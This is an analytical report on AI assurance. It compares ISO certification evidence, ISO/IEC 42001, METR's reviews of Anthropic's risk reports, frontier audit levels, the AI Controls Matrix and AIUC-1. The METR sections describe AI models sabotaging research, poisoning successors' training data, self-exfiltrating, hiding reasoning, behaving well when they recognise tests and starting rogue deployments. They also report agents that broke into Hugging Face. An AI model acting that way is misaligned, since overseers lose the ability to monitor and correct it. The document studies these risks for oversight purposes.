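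Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. It assumes, among other things, that emissions affect compliance only by making a facility more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption because the rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than emission levels, and they got similar results without it. They also acknowledge that they had no data on other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, which might explain some of the benefit. The study is decent evidence for a benefit, but the 25-day estimate is much less certain than the raw gap.

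In a later book, Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members on average also pollute less.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Those that survived also had faster growth in sales, employment and payroll, and their injury rates fell slightly.

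Matching makes the two groups similar in ways the researchers can observe, but it cannot account for a manager's plans. A company that expects to grow may get a certificate because its new customers will ask for one, and a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to pay for an audit. Some of the difference in survival could therefore come from which companies choose to get certified, rather than from certification itself.

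Workplace safety is the closest of these fields to AI safety, because the aim is to prevent harm. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies. Of these, 1,898 were certified to OHSAS 18001, then the main international standard for managing health and safety at work. Managers reported their companies' accidents over the previous two years, and the survey staff checked the answers against outside data where they could.

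| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all sectors | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all sectors | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal, all sectors | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, construction | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, construction | 0.64 | 5.33 |

Across all sectors, the only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, where certified companies did worse. This is weak evidence that certification causes deaths, because fatal accidents are so rare that a few can change the average, and the gap came mostly from mining and manufacturing.

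In a survey by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, certified construction companies had far fewer minor and serious accidents than uncertified ones. But they were also larger, and larger companies tended to have fewer minor accidents whether or not they were certified. After adjusting for sector and size, the researchers found that certification was associated with slightly fewer minor accidents but not significantly associated with serious ones. Because the survey covered a single period, it could not show whether any company improved after certification.

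The clearest finding was that sectors with more minor and serious accidents had a higher share of certified companies, probably because customers and the public put more pressure on dangerous industries. According to Bureau Veritas, a firm that sells such certificates, a 2021 Harvard study found that each additional injury or illness lowered a company's probability of adopting a certified safety system in the next two years by 21%. Both findings can be true if the safer companies within dangerous industries certify first.

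Other studies of OHSAS 18001 disagree about its effect. *An Assessment of the OHSAS 18001 Certification Process* (Abad, Lafuente and Vilajosana, 2013) followed 149 Spanish firms from 2006 to 2009 and found that accident rates fell among those that adopted the standard. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite small studies in Colombia and Iran that found no significant improvement.

### Certificates without a change in practice

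These results may be mixed because certified companies differ in how seriously they take the standard. A company can write the procedures, pass the audit and otherwise carry on as before, which researchers call decoupling.

Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001. Managers' descriptions of the system differed from what people did, and each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is. But Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite many studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 in which the benefits depended largely on how a company put the standard into practice, and especially on whether managers and employees were involved.

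Larkfield, the fictional furniture shop, could easily end up like this. Suppose it writes a shutdown procedure for its customer-service agent and runs a drill every year in the week before the auditors arrive. The auditors do their job properly, but they see Larkfield at its best, with a procedure, a record and staff who remember what to do. Six months later, the trained employee has left and nobody on the weekend shift knows the procedure exists.

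Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits keep ISO 14001 members from neglecting the standard, but they have no direct evidence of this. The auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders, which is a reason for caution.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings from Gujarat may not apply to other sectors or countries, so the experiment does not show that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are dishonest. But they believe every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest, and they name ISO 14001 certification as an example. They also think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with a few well-known firms, but that recent US history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

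ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers face some stricter rules on impartiality than the Gujarat auditors did, and the tables of audit times make it harder to win business by skipping work. But qualifications and periodic recertification did not keep the Gujarat auditors honest. A certifier also knows when its accreditation body is observing it, whereas the engineering colleges repeated the Gujarat auditors' measurements unannounced.

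Accreditation bodies could similarly send a second team to a random fifth of newly certified companies and compare the two teams' lists of nonconformities. This would work well for requirements such as holding a management review. A disagreement over a requirement that is not audit-grade would not count against the first team.

The older standards also operated alongside enforced laws. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's water and electricity cut off, and the plants with the most to fear from the regulator reduced their pollution. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if environmental law were weaker. A company that neglects ISO/IEC 42001 risks losing its certificate and perhaps some customers, which is a much smaller threat unless the law adds a penalty.

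Measurement is the biggest difference between these fields and AI. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could check it. AI developers have no agreed unit for harm or near misses, so one company might log an event that another ignores. Certification could make a company look worse, because a company with a better reporting process finds more incidents.

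The worst outcomes are the rarest, which makes it hard to measure whether certification prevents them. A sample of more than 5,000 Spanish companies was too small to determine whether certification affects deaths at work. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so comparing their rates of catastrophe will never be a useful way to evaluate a certificate.

### Studies of ISO/IEC 42001 itself

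We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems safer or reduces incidents. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption "thin" and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

The existing research consists mostly of opinions. Mazzinghy, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Benefits of the ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System*, asked professionals in Brazilian logistics to rate 15 possible benefits of the standard from 0 to 10. The 44 who replied gave most weight to customer satisfaction, efficiency, innovation, and the company's image and competitive advantage. The survey did not compare companies before and after adoption, so it does not show whether anyone has received these benefits.

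Such results can sound stronger when others cite them. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, lists the Brazilian survey among empirical studies that "report operational benefits following ISO 42001 implementation".

According to the AI Standards Hub, BSI has interviewed 16 people, including compliance officers and engineers, at organisations that adopted the standard early. Their experience of using it may help other companies prepare. But they were describing their own organisations to a body that sells certification, and there was no comparison group.

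Researchers could run a better study without waiting for a catastrophe. They could measure how long companies take to stop an AI system in an unannounced drill, before certification and again a year after it, and compare the results with those of similar companies that have not yet applied. Larkfield's drill in the week before the audit would not improve its results in such a study.

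## METR's reviews of Anthropic: starting from a safety claim

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks a company against a standard. An outside reviewer can instead start from a safety claim, which is a developer's own statement about the risk of its systems, and assess whether the evidence supports it. METR, one of the two research organisations that examined OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed a series of such claims by Anthropic. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so readers can compare what they learn about the same company from each kind of check.

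### The first claim

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of a risk report that its safety policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

The claim covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself to computers that Anthropic does not control. Three arguments applied to all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

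For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from the company's tests for misaligned behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy. They also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that nobody at Anthropic knew of a reason the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent.

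The checklist led to the most useful discovery of the review. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of what it writes, which makes monitoring the reasoning less useful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The company then revised parts of its report.

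Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it completed only one interview before publishing. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into newer models than older ones.

METR rated 16 claims from the report. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could have learned to pursue a misaligned goal by something like instinct, without writing the goal down. The model might also recognise tests in the same way and behave well for that reason. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

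### The later reviews

In its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected that they had missed other similar behaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

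That last piece of evidence is sensible to use, but nobody has it before a model is released, so a reviewer who needs it cannot help a developer decide whether to release the model. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, which could go on for a long time before anyone called it an incident.

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research and development (R&D), where AI systems do the work of developing AI. It did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion.

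Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight main claims behind the new rating. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is a much narrower reassurance than the pilot report's argument that Opus 4 was unreliable at anything very complex, an argument Anthropic could hardly have made about its newer models.

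Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

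Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is their most serious doubt, because a "low" rating is weak evidence of low risk if a dangerous model would probably have received it too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader starts out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely, and that the methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give it 60% of the time when the risk is high, the rating should raise the reader's confidence in low risk only from 50% to about 61% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)). If they give it just 5% of the time when the risk is high, the rating should raise that confidence to 95%.

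A safety argument based on limited capabilities also gets weaker each time the models improve, and the developer then needs a new one. A developer that relies on good safeguards can hope to keep relying on them, at least for a while.

### More access, less published evidence

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic changed the terms for later ones. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Six METR staff moved into its offices. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review under the old terms, although it made no redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that it has no veto under the new terms. It can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according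 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published its first results from this arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated R&D.

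Readers can check little of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

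This is better than silent redaction, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. They could follow its reasoning much better in October 2025, when METR had seen far less. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. The November redactions make this harder.

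### Four companies in one assessment

Anthropic chose the claim in all these reviews, but METR set its own question for a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the study, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether the AI agents that these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

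The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used the models. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the attempt would succeed despite the safeguards. It tested the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess whether they would attempt harm, it collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests. To assess whether an attempt would succeed, it examined the companies' monitoring, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

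According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, using a prototype that METR may never have seen, so the incident cannot confirm or refute the findings, though it fits them fairly well. OpenAI did not know for about a week that the agents had got out. Once it investigated its own models, it linked them to the break-in within a day, but the ability to investigate offers little protection if nobody has a reason to start.

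METR considers this kind of periodic, company-wide assessment much more promising for misalignment than a report on each model when it is publicly released. A company may use its most capable model only internally, and a review timed to public releases would cover that model too late or not at all.

### The reviews beside the certificate

Anthropic's certificate covers its Claude models, their deployments and the supporting research, so its stated scope overlaps considerably with what METR reviewed. But the two checks differ in almost every respect.

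| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The AI management system | Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk from its models |
| Criteria | Clauses 4 to 10 and the controls Anthropic applies | Whether evidence and reasoning support each claim, in METR's judgement |
| Evidence | A sample of records, interviews and observation of staff at work | Risk reports, test results and written answers; one employee interview in 2025 |
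| Access | Whatever the certifier considers adequate; otherwise no audit | Whatever Anthropic grants, from the report alone to employee-like access |
| Auditor's standing | Accredited firm that the client pays and that may not advise it | Nonprofit with technical expertise and no accreditation for this work |
| Conclusion | The system conforms; the audit report is private | Agreement or disagreement, with reasons and doubts in public |
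| Shelf life | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | No expiry date; tied to particular models or a cut-off date |

Readers can learn far more from METR's reviews than from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about whether Claude might sabotage Anthropic's safety research, because the certificate doesn't address that question. The reviews are less useful for learning whether Anthropic assigns responsibility for its risks and corrects its mistakes, because a company could write a persuasive risk report and still have nobody on duty who knows when to stop a test.

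How long each assessment stays valid is the hardest thing to compare. The certificate remains valid when a new model comes out because it covers the organisation, but the new model may make some of the organisation's procedures inadequate. METR's pilot review applied to later models only if they fell within limits that Anthropic had specified in its report. This arrangement is more honest, but readers have to work out whether the current model still falls within those limits.

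### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that combine the two approaches. Outside experts with secure access to private information would verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and would include models that the developer uses only internally.

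They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can address or rule out | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly faults in a particular system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company, though not serious deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
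| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, though not serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest untested assumptions | Materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL also reflects how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word, unlike the "reasonable" and "limited" levels of assurance that accountants give. A team could spend a year on its analysis and still be at AAL-1 if the company had chosen all the documents.

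METR's pilot review looks like AAL-1, since it relied heavily on Anthropic's answers and could barely test them. Its work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably closer to AAL-2. METR could not have ruled out at either level that Anthropic was hiding something important, and the certificate cannot rule it out either.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as "nascent". There was already a precedent for outsiders examining an AI company's internal processes, since Anthropic had held its certificate for a year and certifiers have to follow detailed rules about access, impartiality and sampling. But the certifiers were checking conformity with general requirements. They did not have to decide whether the processes were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, or publish their reasons. METR's reviews are the better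 precedent for that much harder job, but they were only a few months old.

Several of the authors, including three at METR, work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted. That is a reason to examine their recommendations closely, but it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### What a claim-based review lacks

The biggest weakness of METR's reviews is their lack of fixed criteria. In the pilot, METR called an issue critical only if it made METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A large gap in Anthropic's evidence could count as non-critical if METR believed the conclusion for other reasons. Another reviewer who read the same documents but put less weight on experience with earlier models might have rated the same gap critical. METR's criteria therefore don't meet the definition used for audit criteria.

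Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate and publish evidence first, because shared standards depend on that evidence. Anthropic's August report contains similarly imprecise claims, such as that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A developer can also change its own thresholds, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 client cannot rewrite clause 9 between audits. The August report lists updated thresholds for automated R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons, though there may be good reasons for the changes.

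Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to it.

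Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. The record on independence is more favourable. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, which a reviewer under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to do. That does not show how METR would behave if it thought the risk was high and Anthropic had a valuable model ready to release.

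A certifier would also object that METR's pilot review assessed work shaped by METR's own advice, which the rules for certification auditors are meant to prevent. METR commented on drafts, Anthropic revised them, and METR then judged the result. This exchange improved the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9.

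A management-system standard supplies much of what these reviews lack. Its requirements are the same for every client, an accreditation body checks the certifier, and the client has to correct the failures that auditors find, whereas METR can only make recommendations. Its first recommendation in the pilot was that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, because "we found no concerning incidents" is a weak argument if the company may not have looked very hard. If Anthropic had departed from its own procedure, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could record a similar gap as a nonconformity, which Anthropic would have to address to keep its certificate.

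Better access won't give evaluators fixed criteria. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement at Anthropic that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

### Dividing the work

An auditor could plausibly use ISO/IEC 42001 for governance and leave the claims about models to technical evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a timetable that would suit this approach, in which auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes such as a new model or a serious incident when they happen, and monitor fast-changing parts of a system automatically. Yearly surveillance audits already fit the periodic reviews of governance.

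Many safety claims would need both a management-system audit and technical testing. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would stop most harmful actions by its internal agents. The monitors cover 90% of the agents' work, they detect 80% of the harmful actions in that work, and staff respond in time to 95% of the resulting alerts. A management-system auditor can check the first and last figures from records and interviews, but checking the second requires testing the monitors. The product of the three figures is about 68%, so nearly a third of harmful actions would not be stopped, even though each figure looks high on its own. Someone has to combine the figures and decide whether the result is good enough, but that isn't the certifier's job and, at present, it isn't clearly anyone else's.

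The certifier and the evaluator would have to exchange information. A certifier needs its client's written consent to share what it has learned, and the developer could give that consent in the contract. The certifier and evaluator should also publish separate conclusions. If they issued a single certificate, readers would assume that the accredited certifier had vouched for the risk estimate, which its auditors would rarely be qualified to judge.

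The division would give METR's doubts more force. At the next surveillance audit, Schellman could ask which manager had read METR's October review, what that manager had decided about the monitoring, and whether anyone had carried out the decision. ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't oblige Anthropic to agree with METR. But if Anthropic had decided to fix the monitoring and then done nothing, the auditors could raise that without judging how dangerous the models are.

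The developer would have to write claims that could turn out to be false. "Likely to be mitigated" is too vague to test, but the evaluator and the auditor could check a claim such as "Our monitors detect at least 80% of the harmful actions that an outside team attempts, and staff respond to each alert within 30 minutes."

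## Turning general requirements into testable ones: the AI Controls Matrix and AIUC-1

MEASURE 2.6 in the AI RMF and control A.6.2.4 in ISO/IEC 42001 are the provisions that bear most directly on whether an AI system is safe. In MEASURE 2.6, NIST calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and within the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST also says the safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times, but gives no values for these.

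A.6.2.4 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). Cyberday's *A.6.2.4* paraphrases it as requiring the organisation to document its procedures for both and specify how and when it will use them.

Neither is a good audit criterion on its own, as the five tests in ISAE 3000 show.

| Test | MEASURE 2.6 | A.6.2.4 |
|---|---|---|
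| Relevance | Good: it concerns the safety of the system | Partial: it concerns the company's way of testing |
| Completeness | Poor: it names no hazard, test or threshold | Poor: it sets no result that a system must achieve |
| Reliability | Poor: auditors can disagree about what demonstrates safety | Fairly good: auditors can see whether the procedures exist |
| Neutrality | Doubtful: the company sets its own tolerance | Doubtful: the company sets its own criteria |
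| Understandability | Fair: the words are plain, but "safe" has many meanings | Good |

MEASURE 2.6 addresses the right question, but auditors cannot answer it consistently. They can give consistent answers under A.6.2.4, but mostly about documents.

Other subcategories don't fill the gap. Under GOVERN 1.3, even how much risk management a company does depends on its own risk tolerance. Under MEASURE 1.1, the company starts by measuring the risks it considers most significant and documents any it will not measure.

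### Two auditors, one test report

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional furniture shop, has tested how its customer-service agent handles refunds. Staff wrote 200 conversations in which a customer asks for a refund they are not owed. The agent refused 196 times and paid out four times. Larkfield's pass mark was 95%, so the agent passed with 98%.

One auditor concludes that Larkfield has achieved MEASURE 2.6. The company mapped the risk, tested for it and found that the result was within its tolerance.

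Another auditor reads the same report and notices that every test conversation contains a single polite request. Real fraudsters would try again with a better story. Even at the 2% rate in the test, somebody who tried 50 times could expect to succeed once and then reuse the wording that worked. This auditor concludes that Larkfield has demonstrated very little about safety.

Both auditors have read MEASURE 2.6 correctly. The second has better judgement about fraud, but MEASURE 2.6 does not require the first to judge the same way. Under A.6.2.4, they would probably agree that Larkfield conforms, because it documented the test and the pass mark, but their agreement would not show whether the agent was safe to use.

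### An audit-grade version

Larkfield could avoid the dispute by writing a narrower criterion before the next test.

| Element | Larkfield's criterion |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent pays a refund to a customer who is not entitled to it |
| System | The version about to go live, with its £200 refund limit |
| Test | Outside testers try to get undeserved refunds, using methods drawn at random from an agreed list of frauds, with up to 20 messages per attempt |
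| Sample size | 299 attempts |
| Threshold | No successful attempts |
| Failing safely | In an unannounced drill, staff stop all refunds within 15 minutes |
| Frequency | Every three months, and before any change to the model, its instructions or the refund limit |
| Evidence | Transcripts, payment records, drill log, the testers' contract, and a copy of the criterion dated before the test |

The sample size is 299 because, if at least 1% of such attempts would succeed, the chance of 299 failures in a row is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. If all 299 attempts fail, that is good evidence that the true success rate is below 1%. If Larkfield expects up to 500 dishonest attempts a month, a 1% success rate would cost it up to 500 × 0.01 × £200 = £1,000 a month, which it has decided it can afford.

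Both auditors would now fail an agent that paid out four times, whatever either of them thought about fraud.

The new criterion would often fail an agent that meets the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would have about a 78% chance of failing (1 − 0.995²⁹⁹). Larkfield could allow one success if it ran 473 attempts, but the same agent would still fail about two times in three. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, whereas a fraudster who finds wording that works can repeat it all weekend. The criterion includes a drill for this reason.

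The biggest drawback of such a specific criterion is that it doesn't generalize. A hospital could not use it for a diagnostic tool, and Larkfield could not use it to find out whether its agent leaks customers' addresses. If Larkfield has eight AI systems with five serious hazards each, it needs 40 such criteria and has to revise them as the systems change.

Precise tests are also easier to game. If Larkfield's engineers knew the exact attempts, they could train the agent to refuse those and little else. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming. They also want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria, not just validate those a company has chosen. Larkfield could agree on the list of fraud methods with the testers, who would keep the exact attempts secret.

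DTS 42119-3, a draft ISO/IEC specification on verification and validation, could help a company choose tests. It covers approaches such as simulation, evaluation and formal methods (mathematical checks on how a system behaves). But it is guidance for all types of organisations, so it is unlikely to contain a pass mark for a shop's refunds.

### The AI Controls Matrix

Few companies could write 40 good criteria alone, so it makes sense for one organisation to write them for many. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a US non-profit, published the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) in 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, with 13 controls, covers model security, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

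CSA provides separate guidance for model developers, companies that build applications on models, cloud providers and others, so a company can see which controls it is responsible for. It also publishes tables mapping the matrix to ISO/IEC 42001, to the AI RMF with its Generative AI Profile, and to three other frameworks. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that CSA presents the AICM as the first vendor-agnostic framework for AI security and governance, although NIST's framework is older and just as independent of vendors.

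Control AIS-05, on application security testing, shows how far the matrix makes general requirements testable. It requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new systems, upgrades and new versions. This is close in substance to A.6.2.4 applied to security, and NIST's crosswalk maps A.6.2.4 to MEASURE 2.6. The wording may well come from elsewhere, since the AICM contains all of CSA's earlier cloud computing matrix.

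The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) break AIS-05 into five checks. Among other things, the auditor verifies that:

- the tests cover training, deployment and the interfaces that customers use;
- the developer has documented what changed since the previous version;
- the developer tests its models against attacks such as data poisoning and mitigates what it finds.

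This is a clear improvement on A.6.2.4, because two auditors would look for much the same things. But the developer still chooses the acceptance criteria, and the auditor has to decide whether the developer has "properly mitigated" the findings. AIS-09 and AIS-10, which cover filtering a model's inputs and outputs, likewise depend on "organisational policies". CSA tells auditors to use professional judgement because the technology and the rules are changing quickly.

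The guidelines are most useful on where to find evidence. For AIS-04, on secure development, the auditor obtains a list of every model the company developed or modified during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment records. The auditor then picks a representative sample and confirms that the company tested each model in it for adversarial attacks, privacy and bias before release. These steps could reveal a research prototype like the one in OpenAI's July incident. However, the company only has to run the tests before release, so a prototype it never releases could still go untested.

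### STAR for AI

A company can report on its own controls by answering the AI-CAIQ, a set of 320 questions based on the matrix. If it publishes the answers in CSA's registry, it reaches Level 1 of the STAR for AI programme. This is still self-assessment, but customers can read the answers and complain if they are wrong, so the company has more reason to be careful than Larkfield had with its private scores.

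*Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) describes how a company can reach a higher level. The company can run its answers through CSA's scoring engine, which returns feedback and an overall score. If it also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publishes it in the registry, it earns "STAR for AI 42001", a provisional form of Level 2. CSA describes Level 2 itself as certification after a third-party audit.

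The provisional level doesn't require an outsider to check the company's controls against all 247 objectives, so buyers could easily misread it. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditors checked the management system, and the scoring engine assessed the company's written description of its controls. A buyer who wants to know whether the company actually tests against data poisoning still has to ask for the test reports.

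A registry listing can also provide little information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 entry from October 2025 but no questionnaire, so readers learn only that Anthropic has a certificate, which the company had announced nine months earlier.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to Larkfield's criterion because it applies to a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces, has 51 requirements in force. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

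AIUC-1 draws on existing lists of attacks. Zeltser says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that its controls map to threats in two well-known security catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The requirement on adversarial testing also suggests using NIST's classification of attacks on AI.

Auditors accredited by AIUC examine the company's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, which certified IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI against ISO/IEC 42001, was the first accredited auditor. BSI also offers the audit of controls, under the name *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

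Six of the 51 requirements provide for third-party testing at least every three months. One of them, D004, covers tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software, such as issuing a refund. Testers check whether they can make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. Judging by the texts, D004 is a narrower version of A.6.2.4 and of the safety evaluation in MEASURE 2.6.

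| | A.6.2.4 | AIS-05 | D004 | Larkfield's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Company's choice | Security failures, including attacks on the model | Unauthorised actions, access or decisions | Undeserved refunds |
| Tester | Company's choice | Company's choice | Qualified third party | Outside testers |
| Sample size | Company's choice | Company's choice | Not stated | 299 attempts |
| Pass mark | Company's choice | Company's choice | Not stated | No successes |
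| Frequency | Company's choice | Continuous automated tests | At least every three months | Every three months and before changes |

D004 specifies who does the testing and how often, both of which A.6.2.4 leaves to the company. But AIUC's published text contains no sample size or pass mark. The description of *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, mentions thousands of adversarial scans that an agent either passes or fails. AIUC therefore seems to apply some pass mark in practice, but a buyer cannot find it in the requirements.

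Requirement C001 also brings back the company's own tolerance. As myctrl.tools reproduces it, a company grades the severity of risks to suit its context and risk tolerance, and D004's testers base their scope and methods on the resulting list. If Larkfield rated undeserved refunds as a minor risk, the testers might spend most of their time on something else.

In its response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC uses its own example of an agent issuing an unauthorised refund. A company would limit its agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its actions, and could require human approval for sensitive ones. Testers would then try to make the agent break these limits. AIUC says that the institution deploying the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This division of responsibility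 is reasonable, but it means that the certificate does not establish whether the agent is safe enough.

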